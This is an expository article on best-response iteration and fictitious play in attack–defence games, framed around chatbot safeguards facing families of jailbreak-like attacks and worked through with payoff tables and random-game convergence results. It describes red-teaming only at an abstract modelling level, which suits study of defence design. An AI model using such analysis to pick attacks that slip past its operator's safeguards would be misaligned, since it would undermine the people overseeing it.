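# Best-response iteration between attack and defence strategies, and what its convergence depends on

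## The attack–defence game and its equilibrium

Best-response iteration is a procedure for finding where a contest between an attacker and a defender might settle. The attacker picks the attack that does best against the current defence, the defender picks the best defence against that attack, and the two keep alternating. If they reach a pair of choices that neither side wants to change, that pair is an equilibrium of the game. They may also continue forever without reaching one. Researchers have used versions of the procedure to place police checkpoints and, more recently, to train language models against misuse. A common claim is that the procedure converges only when both sides choose from restricted lists of options. Judging that claim requires some game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

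### Players, options and payoffs

A game needs players, a set of options for each player, and a payoff for every combination of choices. For example, the defender might be a company whose chatbot should refuse certain dangerous requests, and the attacker someone who wants answers to them. The attacker's options are *attack families*, groups of attacks that share a method, such as wrapping the request in a piece of fiction, and that the analysis treats as one option. The defender's options are *safety configurations*, which are complete settings of all the safeguards. A strict input filter with light monitoring is one configuration, and the same filter with heavy monitoring is another. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the word in much the same way in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, where a configuration fixes which corridors of a site get a sensor, of what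 type, and where the readings are processed, all within a budget and a limit on false alarms.

A player's *menu* is the finite list of options that the player may use in the analysis. Suppose each menu has three entries. The table below gives invented numbers for the share of attacks that succeed.

| | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **A2** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **A3** | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

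We assume for now that the attacker only wants a high number and the defender only wants a low one. One side's gain is then exactly the other's loss, so this is a *zero-sum game*. A single table can describe it, because each entry is the attacker's payoff and the defender's payoff is minus that entry.

### Why one configuration is not enough

A *best response* is an option that does at least as well as any other against a given strategy of the opponent. The attacker's best response is A3 against D1, A1 against D2 and A2 against D3, and each succeeds with probability 0.6. So if the defender always uses the same configuration and the attacker finds out which, the defender cannot hold the attacker's success rate below 0.6. An attacker who always uses the same attack family can also be exploited, because for each family there is a configuration that cuts its success rate to 0.1.

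A *pure strategy* is a single option played with certainty. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. In a zero-sum game, a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is called a *saddle point*. Its entry in the table must be the highest in its column, or the attacker would switch rows, and the lowest in its row, or the defender would switch columns. Here the three 0.6 entries are the highest in their columns, but they are also the highest in their rows, so the table has no saddle point and the best responses cycle.

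Adding a fourth configuration, D4, that refuses every request would change this. Every attack scores 0 against D4. The attacker cannot raise that score by switching families, and the defender cannot lower it by switching configurations, so each entry in the new column is a saddle point. Nobody would want to run this chatbot, but the payoffs don't reflect that because they leave out users with innocent requests.

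Even a very simple game can lack a stable pair of pure strategies. Lin and colleagues give an example with two routes to two different targets and one perfect sensor. If the sensor is on the first route, the attacker takes the second, and the defender would then prefer to have the sensor there. The same argument applies, with the routes swapped, if the sensor is on the second route. If the defender deploys nothing, the attacker takes both routes, and the defender gains by deploying the sensor. These are the defender's only choices, so no pure pair is stable.

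### The equal mix and the minimax theorem

A *mixed strategy* is a probability distribution over options. Suppose the attacker plays family *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and the defender plays configuration *j* with probability *q*ⱼ. The expected share of successful attacks is then the sum of *p*ᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ *q*ⱼ over all pairs, where *s*ᵢⱼ is the table entry.

If the defender uses each configuration a third of the time, A1 succeeds at a rate of (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 1/3. The rows for A2 and A3 contain the same three numbers in another order, so they also give 1/3. Mixing the families doesn't help the attacker, because a mixture's success rate is an average of the families' rates. Each column of the table also adds up to 1, so an attacker who plays each family a third of the time gets 1/3 whatever the defender does. The two equal mixes therefore form a Nash equilibrium, since neither side gains by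 changing alone.

Could a cleverer mix do better for the defender? Let *w* be the success rate of the best attack against some mix (*q*₁, *q*₂, *q*₃). Then *w* is at least as large as the rate of each attack family:

- *w* ≥ 0.1*q*₁ + 0.6*q*₂ + 0.3*q*₃
- *w* ≥ 0.3*q*₁ + 0.1*q*₂ + 0.6*q*₃
- *w* ≥ 0.6*q*₁ + 0.3*q*₂ + 0.1*q*₃

Adding the three lines gives 3*w* ≥ *q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ = 1, so *w* cannot fall below 1/3. The same addition over the columns shows that the attacker cannot guarantee more than 1/3. The *value* of the game is 1/3, the payoff that both sides can guarantee with optimal mixed strategies. The defender's guarantee has improved from 0.6 to 1/3 without any new safeguards.

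Every finite zero-sum game has a value in this sense. This is the minimax theorem, and the first proof is due to von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*. Write *S* for the table and *S*(*p*, *q*) for the expected result of two mixes. Then

max over *p* of (min over *q* of *S*(*p*, *q*)) = min over *q* of (max over *p* of *S*(*p*, *q*)).

On the left, the attacker announces a mixed strategy first and the defender replies to it. On the right, the defender announces first and the attacker replies. The order makes no difference with mixed strategies, whereas with pure strategies the attacker gets 0.1 by going first and 0.6 by going second.

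Roughgarden (2017), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives the proof through linear programming, the optimisation of a linear quantity under linear constraints. A player replying to a known mix does not need to randomise, because some pure option always does at least as well as any mixture. The first mover therefore needs to consider only a finite list of replies, each of which gives one inequality, as in the three lines above. The defender makes *w* as small as those inequalities permit. The attacker faces the mirror-image problem, called the dual, and by a standard theorem the two problems have the same optimal value. Computers can solve linear programs in time polynomial in the size of the table, so the proof also provides a way to compute an equilibrium. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same payoffs, so the defender can look for any of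 them.

The theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that two players who keep responding to each other will reach it. To judge whether they do, we need a measure of how far they are from equilibrium. The *equilibrium gap* is the score of the best attack on the defender's mix minus the score under the best defence against the attacker's mix. If the defender plays D1 and the attacker plays A3, the best attack on D1 scores 0.6, the best defence against A3 gives 0.1, and the gap is 0.5. If the defender splits evenly between D1 and D2 while the attacker mixes equally over all three families, the best attack is A3 at 0.45, the best defence gives 1/3, and the gap is about 0.12. When both players mix equally over all their options, the gap is zero. The value of the game always lies between the two scores, so a gap of 0.02 determines the value to within 0.02. It also means that neither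 side could gain more than 0.02 by switching, which is the usual definition of an approximate equilibrium.

### What a mixed defence is in practice

A mixed defence selects one configuration at random rather than combining parts of several. Lin and colleagues note that, for their sensors, each draw from the mix gives one complete configuration and does not deploy fractions of devices. The chatbot's operator would draw D1, D2 or D3 at random, for example once per session, and apply that configuration in full.

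The equal mix limits every attack to 1/3 even if the attacker has read the operator's policy document and knows the odds. The draw itself must stay secret, because an attacker who learns that today's configuration is D1 plays A3 and gets 0.6 again. If a few low-effort probes at the start of a session can identify the configuration, the mix gives the defender very little protection.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) study a defender who must tell attackers from ordinary users and an attacker who adapts his behaviour to pass as ordinary. In most instances of interest, they find no equilibrium in pure strategies, so any equilibrium involves randomising. The defender does best to draw a detection threshold at random from a particular range, whereas most spam filters in use have a fixed threshold.

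The 1/3 figure is an average. In sessions where A3 meets D1, the attack still works 60% of the time. *MAGIC* (2026), a paper on training language-model attackers and defenders together, objects to an earlier guarantee by Liu and colleagues on similar grounds, because safety in expectation permits individual unsafe responses as long as the others compensate. The defender probably cares about the average for a nuisance like spam, but for a harm that must not happen even once, lowering the average helps and is not enough.

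### Costs, and games that are only roughly zero-sum

So far the two sides have cared only about the share of attacks that succeed, but real attackers and defenders also have costs. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) divides each side's costs into initial costs, which do not depend on use, and ongoing costs, which grow with every attack or every use of the defence. Either side may then do better by not acting. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), which concerns attacks on models that vehicles train jointly, the attacker attacks only if the gain covers the cost of attacking, and the defender defends only if the damage avoided covers the cost of defending. A costly defence against an attacker who doesn't attack is therefore never an equilibrium, since the defender would save money by switching it off.

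An attack–defence game is no longer zero-sum when the defender has costs that the attacker does not gain, but this often makes little difference. In the model of Dritsoula and colleagues, the defender loses what the attacker gains and also bears a cost for false alarms on ordinary users. This cost depends only on the defender's choice, so adding it to the attacker's payoff does not change the attacker's decisions. The resulting game is exactly zero-sum and has the same best responses and equilibria as the original. *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game* (2012) uses the name "almost zero-sum" for games of this kind. Similarly, if a cost depends only on the attacker's choice, adding it to the defender's payoff makes the game zero-sum without changing the defender's best responses.

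Suppose D1 has a running cost equivalent to 0.1 on the scale of the table, while D2 and D3 are free. In equilibrium the defender still plays each configuration a third of the time, because the attacker's payoffs have not changed and this mix keeps the attacker indifferent. The attacker's mix shifts to about 0.46 on A1, 0.35 on A2 and 0.19 on A3. A1 is the attack family that D1 handles best, and without the extra A1 attacks the defender would stop using D1. The share of successful attacks stays at 1/3, but the defender's total loss, including running costs, rises to about 0.37.

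The trick fails when the two sides put different weights on the same event. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that their result requires the attacker to lose exactly as much from detection as the defender gains. Lin and colleagues let the players value each target differently, so their game is not zero-sum in general. Outside the zero-sum case, some guarantees of the minimax theorem no longer hold. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, point out that when such a game has several equilibria and each player picks a strategy from a different one, a player can end up with less than he could have guaranteed himself.

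A modeller can also keep the game zero-sum by leaving out one of the defender's objectives, but the equilibrium may then be useless. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) analyse a language model under attack from a user who spreads a harmful request over many innocent-looking turns. When scored on harm alone, the game is finite and zero-sum, so it has a value. But if refusals are always safe, a model that refuses everything is an optimal defender, which is the D4 problem again. They therefore treat helpfulness as a separate objective and look, among the defenders that never fail, for the one most useful to benign users in the worst case.

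### Why search by iteration

A linear program finds the equilibrium of a three-by-three table directly, so no iterative procedure is needed, but real menus of strategies can be far larger. Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*, started from the Mumbai police's problem of placing a limited number of inspection checkpoints on the city's roads. Ten checkpoints on 200 stretches of road allow more than 10¹⁶ placements, each of which would need its own column in the table. With n possible attacks, the classifiers of Dritsoula and colleagues can number 2ⁿ, which is over a billion for thirty attacks. *Games Over Observation Spaces in Multi-Agent Capture the Flag* (2026) uses best responses because the defence has too many pure strategies for linear programming to be practical.

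A best response can be found without the table. Once the opponent's strategy is fixed, finding the best response is an ordinary optimisation problem with one player, and there may be a good method for solving it. In the model of Lin and colleagues, an attacker who knows the sensor configuration wants the route with the highest chance of escaping detection. That chance is a product of one factor per corridor. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the best route without listing the others. If the configuration is instead drawn from a mix and the attacker can't see the draw, this method no longer works in general. Lin and colleagues prove that finding the exact best response is then NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

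Roughgarden gives a different kind of reason to care about iteration. Linear programming algorithms look nothing like the way players make decisions, so a computer's ability to find an equilibrium is weak evidence that real opponents will reach one. By contrast, a red team that probes the current safeguards and engineers who patch what it finds are already playing something close to best responses.

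## The alternating loop and why it stops or cycles

The simplest way to iterate best responses is for the two sides to take turns. Game theorists call this best-response dynamics, although they also use the name for versions in which both sides adjust at once. The *alternating loop* is the version with strict turns:

1. The attacker starts with any attack family.
2. The defender switches to the configuration with the lowest success rate against that family.
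3. The attacker switches to the family with the highest success rate against that configuration.
4. If the attacker's family has not changed, the loop stops. Otherwise it returns to step 2.

If the attacker keeps the same family in step 3, each side's choice is a best response to the other's, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, the pair is also a saddle point. Both sides play only pure strategies in the loop, so the loop cannot settle on a mixed equilibrium, even if the game has no other equilibrium.

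### Following the arrows

Suppose for now that there are no ties, so every option has exactly one best response. We can then draw each option as a point, with one arrow from it to the opponent's best response. In the three-by-three table from before, the arrows from the attack families run A1 → D1, A2 → D2 and A3 → D3, and those from the configurations run D1 → A3, D2 → A1 and D3 → A2. The loop simply follows the arrows. A run that starts at A1 visits D1, A3, D3, A2 and D2, and then returns to A1:

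| Move | Attacker | Defender | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender picks D1 | A1 | D1 | 0.1 |
| Attacker picks A3 | A3 | D1 | 0.6 |
| Defender picks D3 | A3 | D3 | 0.1 |
| Attacker picks A2 | A2 | D3 | 0.6 |
| Defender picks D2 | A2 | D2 | 0.1 |
| Attacker picks A1 | A1 | D2 | 0.6 |

The success rate jumps between 0.1 and 0.6 forever, and the equilibrium gap is 0.5 after every move. An engineer who measured the rate only after each patch would see 0.1 every time and might conclude that the safeguards work.

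On finite menus without ties, every run ends in a pure equilibrium or a cycle. With *m* attack families and *n* configurations, there are only *m* + *n* options, so the run must eventually return to one it has already visited. Each option has only one best response, so from there the run repeats the same sequence. This sequence alternates between the two sides, so it contains an even number of options. If it contains two, they are best responses to each other and form a pure equilibrium. If it contains four or more, no two neighbouring options form an equilibrium, because the run would then alternate between those two and never reach the others.

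The proof needs a finite menu only to guarantee that the loop's behaviour eventually repeats, which is much weaker than convergence. On an infinite menu, a run may keep finding new options, though it can also cycle or approach an equilibrium.

Because each option has only one outgoing arrow, two different cycles never share an option, and two runs that reach the same option follow the same path from then on (Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang, 2026, *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*). Each starting option therefore leads to exactly one equilibrium or cycle.

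Ties complicate this slightly because an option can then have several arrows. The proof still works if each player breaks ties by a fixed rule, but a bad rule can produce pointless cycles. For example, if every entry in the table were the same, every pair would be an equilibrium, but the players could keep switching between equally good options. Letting a player switch only for a strict gain is safer. The proof then uses pairs of options instead of single options, and the number of pairs is also finite.

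### Missing an equilibrium that exists

The three-by-three table has no saddle point, so the loop had nothing to converge to. It can also fail when there is one. Suppose the attacker gains a general-purpose family A0 and the defender a general-purpose configuration D0:

| | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A0** | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **A1** | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| **A2** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
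| **A3** | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The entry for A0 against D0 is the highest in its column and the lowest in its row, so it is a saddle point and the value of the game is 0.35. But A0 is not the best attack on D1, D2 or D3, because some specialised family gets 0.6 against each of them. D0 is not the best defence against A1, A2 or A3, because some specialised configuration holds each of them to 0.1. The old arrows and the old cycle therefore remain. The only arrow into A0 comes from D0, and the only arrow into D0 comes from A0, so a run that starts at any other option never reaches the saddle point.

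If the two sides begin at A0 and D1, the result depends on who moves first. A defender moving first would switch to D0 and the loop would stop, whereas an attacker moving first would switch to A3 and the loop would enter the cycle. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2017) gives another four-by-four example in which the outcome is an equilibrium or a cycle depending on who moves first.

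The equilibrium gap distinguishes the cycle from the saddle point, since it is zero at the saddle point and 0.5 everywhere on the cycle. The average success rate over one round of the cycle is (0.1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.35, which happens to equal the value of the game, so the average doesn't show that the loop is cycling.

If D0 is removed again and the attacker can still use A0, that attack family succeeds 40% of the time against every remaining defence configuration, whereas the equal mix of A1, A2 and A3 guaranteed only 1/3. In equilibrium the attacker plays only A0, while the defender still has to mix configurations. A loop that does not start with A0 never tries it, because A0 is not the best attack on any single configuration. For the same reason, a red team that reported only the most successful attack on the current safeguards would never report A0.

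Karelas and colleagues show that in large random tables, the number of arrows into an option approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1. About 37% of options therefore have no arrow into them, and the loop can visit them only by starting there.

Players can sometimes escape a cycle by accepting any switch that improves their payoff, rather than always choosing the best one. Suppose the attacker is at A1 and the defender at D1 in the four-by-four table. Switching to A3 gives the attacker the largest gain, but switching to A0 also raises the payoff, from 0.1 to 0.4. If the attacker switches to A0, the defender's only improving switch is to D0, which brings the players to the saddle point. Players who choose at random among their improving switches will eventually reach it. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang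 and colleagues, 2022) cites a more general result by Amiet, Collevecchio and Hamza that in large random two-player games, such "better" responses reach a pure equilibrium with high probability whenever one exists. The original three-by-three table has no pure equilibrium, so better responses cannot settle there either.

### Games in which the loop always converges

The loop converges from every starting point if the arrows contain no cycle of four or more options. Several known classes of games have this property.

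One option *strictly dominates* another if it does better against everything the opponent can do. A game is *dominance-solvable* if we can delete dominated options, then those that have become dominated as a result, and so on until each side has one option left. A best response is never a dominated option, so after each side has moved once, the run uses only options that survive the first round of deletions. After each side moves again, it uses only those that survive the second, and so on until it reaches the last remaining pair. For example, the refuse-everything configuration D4 dominates D1, D2 and D3, so the defender adopts it at the first opportunity and keeps it.

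The loop can also converge when neither player has a dominated option. Wiese and Heinrich (2020), in *The Frequency of Convergent Games under Best-Response Dynamics*, point to coordination games, in which both players want to match each other. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) studies the smallest case, with two options per player. When players learn quickly enough, dominance-solvable and coordination games converge immediately to a pure equilibrium, while a cycle of best responses is enough to prevent convergence.

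In a *potential game*, a single function of both players' choices, called the potential, rises whenever either player switches to an option that gives that player a higher payoff. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the concept in 1996. Every change of option in the loop raises the potential, so the loop can never return to an earlier pair, and with finitely many pairs it must stop. The simplest example is a *common-interest game*, in which both players receive the same payoff, and that payoff is the potential.

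Can a zero-sum game between an attacker and a defender have an *exact* potential, a function that changes by exactly what a player gains when that player switches strategy? Here *s*(*i*, *j*) is the success rate of family *i* against configuration *j*, and *P*(*i*, *j*) is the potential.

- When the attacker switches families, *P* and *s* change by the same amount. So *P* − *s* does not depend on *i*, and we can write *P* − *s* = *g*(*j*).
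- When the defender switches configurations, *P* and −*s* change by the same amount. So *P* + *s* does not depend on *j*, and we can write *P* + *s* = *h*(*i*).

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

*s*(*i*, *j*) = ½*h*(*i*) − ½*g*(*j*).

The success rate must therefore be the sum of an attack term and a defence term. Conversely, if *s*(*i*, *j*) = *a*(*i*) + *b*(*j*), then *a*(*i*) − *b*(*j*) is an exact potential. The attack family with the highest *a* is then best against every configuration, and the defence configuration with the lowest *b* is best against every family, so there is hardly any need to iterate.

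Our three-by-three table doesn't have this form. If it split into one term for each player, the entries for A1 against D1 and A2 against D2 would have the same sum as those for A1 against D2 and A2 against D1, but the sums are 0.2 and 0.9. The example is difficult because each configuration is good against some attacks and poor against others, and an exact potential rules that out. Running costs don't change this, because a cost that depends only on a player's own choice can go into that player's term of the potential.

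An *ordinal* potential is a weaker condition, since it only has to rise when the switching player gains and fall when that player loses. Some zero-sum games have one even though a player's best choice depends on the opponent. Suppose there are two families and two configurations, and one family is more successful against both. The attacker then never gains by switching back from that family, so dominance again prevents a cycle, even if the defender's best configuration depends on the family.

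In a *supermodular* game, each player's options lie on a scale, and a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the other. For example, two states may want to keep pace with each other's military spending. If one state raises its spending, the other's best reply is at least as high as before, which makes the first state's next choice at least as high again. If the first change is a cut, the same reasoning leads to further cuts. The choices move in only one direction, so on a finite scale they must stop. Pangallo and colleagues include supermodular games among those without best-response cycles. But the argument requires a single scale for each side. If configurations vary in both filter strictness and monitoring, one may be stricter and the other more closely monitored, so neither is higher and the proof no longer works.

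Supermodularity is of little use in zero-sum games. If a stricter filter increases the attacker's benefit from extra effort, then extra effort must reduce the defender's benefit from a stricter filter by the same amount, because the payoffs are opposite. Both sides can satisfy the condition only if these effects are zero, which is the earlier case where the table splits into an attacker term and a defender term.

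A game is *weakly acyclic* if, from every pair of choices, some sequence of best responses leads to a pure equilibrium, even if other sequences cycle. Players who move in random order will eventually follow such a sequence. With two players and no ties, a game is weakly acyclic only if it has no best-response cycles, because when both current options lie on the same cycle, the next move stays on it whoever moves. The concept is more useful with three or more players, or when players accept any improvement. In the four-by-four table, for example, a sequence of improvements leads from every pair to the saddle point, although the alternating loop can cycle.

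### How often random games converge

Most games belong to none of these classes. Researchers study how often the loop converges in general by filling tables with random payoffs and following the players' best responses.

The simplest assumption is that all payoffs are independent, so knowing what one player gets from a pair of options doesn't help predict what the other gets. Heinrich and colleagues show that with two players and *m* options each, the loop reaches a pure equilibrium with probability close to √(π/*m*) when *m* is large, or about 0.18 for *m* = 100. This approximation is too high when there are few options. Their exact formula gives 0.77 for three options and 0.48 for ten.

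The square root comes from the same reasoning as the birthday problem of how many people it takes before two share a birthday. Until the run repeats itself, each new best response is a random draw from *m* options. With probability 1/*m*, the draw is the option the run has just left, which gives an equilibrium. The draw may also be an option from earlier in the run, which closes a longer cycle. This becomes more likely with every move, and on average a repeat occurs after roughly √(π*m*) moves. The run therefore has about √(π*m*) chances to reach an equilibrium, each with probability 1/*m*, so the overall probability is about √(π/*m*).

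Heinrich and colleagues also find that in large games a run is about as likely to end at a pure equilibrium as in a cycle of any given short length, such as four or six options. By their formula, with 100 options per side, half of all runs have reached an equilibrium or a cycle by about the 17th move, and 99% by about the 43rd.

The loop is more likely to converge from one random start than from every start. Wiese and Heinrich derive the exact share of two-player games that converge from every start, which is 76% with three options per side and 39% with ten. Games that contain both an equilibrium and a cycle account for the gap between the two measures. With 30 options per side, Pangallo and colleagues find that 36% of games have no pure equilibrium, 16% have no cycle, and 48% have both. When payoffs are independent, the loop therefore often misses an equilibrium that exists, as in the example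 with A0 and D0.

Random zero-sum games usually have no saddle point to miss. Consider one entry in an *n*-by-*n* table, together with the *n* − 1 others in its column and the *n* − 1 others in its row. It is a saddle point if it exceeds all the others in its column and is below all the others in its row. Of the (2*n* − 1)! possible orderings of these entries, ((*n* − 1)!)² satisfy this. There are *n*² entries, so the expected number of saddle points is

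*n*² ((*n* − 1)!)² / (2*n* − 1)! = (*n*!)² / (2*n* − 1)!.

Karelas and colleagues credit this formula to Goldman, who published it in 1957. A zero-sum table without ties has at most one saddle point, so the expected number of saddle points equals the probability that one exists. This probability is an upper limit on how often the loop can converge.

| Options per side | Independent payoffs: loop reaches an equilibrium | Zero-sum: a saddle point exists | Common interest: expected number of equilibria |
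|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.0001 | 5.3 |
| 100 | about 0.17 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁷ | 50 |

With ten options on each side, the loop can converge in only about one random zero-sum game in 9,000. In the rest, every run ends in a cycle. Pangallo and colleagues also vary the correlation between the players' payoffs, where −1 means zero-sum and 0 means uncorrelated. With ten options per side, only 2.7% of games are free of cycles at a correlation of −0.7, compared with 39% when payoffs are independent. So the loop is likely to do badly even when the attacker's and defender's interests are not completely opposed.

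Karelas and colleagues find that cycles follow nearly the same pattern in large zero-sum games as in games with independent payoffs. The expected number of cycles with 2ℓ options is about 1/ℓ for any fixed ℓ of at least 2. A large table therefore has on average half a four-option cycle and a third of a six-option cycle, and about 28% of large tables contain at least one six-option cycle like the one in our example. The total number of cycles grows only like ½ log *n*, and the length of the longest one like √*n*. So even in a very large table, all runs end in one of a few cycles, and most options lie outside them.

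In common-interest games, by contrast, Karelas and colleagues prove that there are no cycles of four or more options. With *n* options on each side, an entry is an equilibrium if it is the highest of the 2*n* − 1 entries in its row and column, so the expected number of equilibria is *n*²/(2*n* − 1), or roughly *n*/2. The loop also reaches an equilibrium quickly. The expected number of paths with *k* arrows is about 2*n*/*k*! when *k* is small compared with √*n*, so with 10,000 options per side, hardly any start is more than eight moves from an equilibrium.

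A small amount of common interest can be enough for the loop to converge if the menus are large. *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs* (Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini, 2022) studies games in which the two players' payoffs coincide with probability *p* at each pair of options and are drawn independently otherwise. For any positive *p*, the probability that the loop reaches a pure equilibrium approaches 1 as the menus grow. A rough calculation suggests why. When a player picks a best response, the opponent gets the same high payoff with probability *p*, and about half the time that payoff is also the opponent's best. Each new move therefore leads to an equilibrium with probability about *p*/2, however large the menus are, while the number of moves before a repeat grows like √*m*, where *m* is the number of options in each menu. With *p* = 0.1, though,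 the menus would need well over 400 options for this effect to dominate. An attacker and a defender who both lose when the service crashes have some common interest, but it is doubtful that they share their best outcomes in this way.

The alternating loop is a crude model of how people or programs learn, so Pangallo and colleagues checked whether its cycles also predict the behaviour of other learning rules. They simulated six rules on 1,000 random games with 20 options per side and 100 starting points per game. Some rules repeated options that had scored well before, while one used a forecast of the opponent's next move. For every rule, the prevalence of best-response cycles was a good predictor of how often learning failed to converge, with a weighted R² above 0.75, where 1 is a perfect fit.

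The agreement was incomplete, partly because a learner with a memory can leave a cycle by choosing a nearly optimal option. In one example, the column player gets 16 for continuing the cycle and 15 for a move that leads to the equilibrium, so a slightly imprecise player might well choose the second. Fictitious play, in which each side responds to the frequencies of all the opponent's past choices, also did better than the loop because it can settle on a mixed equilibrium. However, *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) cites Shapley's 1964 proof that it does not do so in every game.

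### Playing order with more than two players

An operator may have separate teams for the input filter and monitoring, each responding to the attacker and to the other team. With three players, the order of moves matters throughout the run, whereas with two it affects only the speed after the first move. The choice of first mover can still decide the outcome of a two-player run, as it did from A0 and D1. If a coin flip decides which of the two moves next, a player who moves twice in a row changes nothing the second time, so the run visits the same pairs as under strict turns with the same first mover but takes about twice as long.

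Heinrich and colleagues use a game of three players with two options each to show how the order of moves affects convergence. If the players move in a fixed order, play from one starting point cycles through four combinations of choices. If the next player to move is picked at random, the players eventually leave the cycle and reach the game's only pure equilibrium.

In large random games where players take turns in a fixed order, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium falls to zero as the number of players or options grows. This probability depends on the product of all the players' option numbers, divided by the largest of them. For three players with ten options each, that is 1,000 / 10 = 100, and in simulations such games converge about as often as a two-player game with 100 options per side. About 63% of large random games have a pure equilibrium, and players who take turns in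 a random order almost always find one if it exists. Amiet and colleagues proved this for games with many players who have two options each, and simulations support it for games with more options.

Heinrich and colleagues also tested three-player schedules that repeat a fixed sequence containing some random turns. A longer random part made convergence more likely, but the runs that converged took more moves on average.

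### Why real attack–defence tables are not random draws

Real tables have structure that random ones lack. A new version of a filter usually catches most of what the old version caught, so the two versions have similar columns. Some attacks are also better than others overall. If the attack families' general success rates differ by at least 0.2, and pairing with a particular configuration changes any rate by at most 0.05 in either direction, the strongest family is best against every configuration and the loop stops almost immediately.

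Other kinds of structure encourage cycles. Engineers often build a safeguard against one particular attack, and attackers then look for what it doesn't cover. The three-by-three table cycles for this reason, not by chance. Real tables could therefore converge either more often or less often than random ones, and none of these random-game studies measures attack–defence tables.

Pangallo and colleagues use random games as a baseline, much as the ecologist Robert May used random ecosystems. May found that large random ecosystems tend to be unstable, so researchers began to ask what makes the many long-lasting real ecosystems different. The figures for random games can't give the probability that a particular company's loop will converge, but they show that convergence shouldn't be assumed. In a competitive game with more than a few options per side, convergence needs an explanation, such as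 a dominant attack family. Having a finite number of options is not a sufficient explanation, and in random games, more options make convergence less likely unless the players share some interests.

For a table of moderate size, the operator can check directly whether the loop stops or cycles. With 100 families and 100 configurations, this takes 200 best-response calculations, one for each option. The operator can then follow the best responses from each option to find all the pure equilibria, all the cycles and which starting options lead to each.

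## Responding to the opponent's whole history

In the alternating loop, each side responds only to the opponent's latest choice, so a defender who patches against A3 ignores A1 and A2. In *fictitious play*, each side instead plays a best response to the frequencies of all the opponent's past choices, as if those choices were sampled from a fixed mix.

Brown (1949) introduced the method in a RAND Corporation report, *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, and published it in 1951. In most modern textbooks, both sides move at once, but Berger (2005) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's players took turns, as in the alternating loop.

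### The first rounds by hand

Let *x*ᵢ be the number of times the attacker has played family *i*, and *y*ⱼ the number of times the defender has played configuration *j*. With turns, each round has two steps:

1. The attacker plays the family with the highest *attack total*, the sum of *s*ᵢⱼ *y*ⱼ over all configurations *j*, and adds 1 to its count.
2. The defender plays the configuration with the lowest *defence total*, the sum of *x*ᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ over all families *i*, and adds 1 to its count.

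Dividing the counts by the number of rounds *t* gives the frequencies, and dividing the totals by *t* gives success rates against those frequencies. The equilibrium gap of the frequencies is therefore the highest attack total minus the lowest defence total, divided by *t*.

The following run on the three-by-three table starts with A1. The counts are in the order A1, A2, A3 and D1, D2, D3.

| Round | Moves | Attacker's counts | Defender's counts | Best attack | Best defence | Gap |
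|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1, D1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A3, D3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | A2, D1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.433 | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| 4 | A3, D3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 0, 2 | 0.45 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| 5 | A2, D2 | 1, 2, 2 | 2, 1, 2 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| 6 | A2, D2 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

The first five moves, A1, D1, A3, D3 and A2, are the same as in the alternating loop. The loop would continue with D2, but in fictitious play the attacker has now used each family once, so all three configurations have a defence total of 1. We break ties in favour of the lowest number, so the defender plays D1. If the defender had picked D2, both sides would have had equal mixes and the gap would have been zero until the next move.

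After 15 rounds each side has played every option five times. The gap is then zero, all totals are level again, and the same 15 rounds repeat. The product of the gap and the number of rounds never exceeds 0.7, and the gap stays below 0.01 from round 65 onwards. This convergence is unusually fast, and the exact return to level totals depends on the table's values being round numbers.

Simultaneous moves converge more slowly here. Starting from A1 and D1, the gap is 0.17 after ten rounds and 0.09 after 31 when both sides move together, compared with 0.05 and 0.02 when they take turns. When both sides play their current best strategies, attack *i* and defence *j*, the totals of *i* and *j* each rise by *s*ᵢⱼ. The highest attack total therefore rises by at least *s*ᵢⱼ, and the lowest defence total rises by at most *s*ᵢⱼ. The difference between them never shrinks, so the gap cannot fall faster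 than 1/*t* under simultaneous play.

### Why the average converges and the latest choice does not

Robinson (1951) proved in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* that the gap of the frequencies tends to zero in every finite zero-sum game, whether the players move simultaneously or alternately. She also remarked that the alternating version seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

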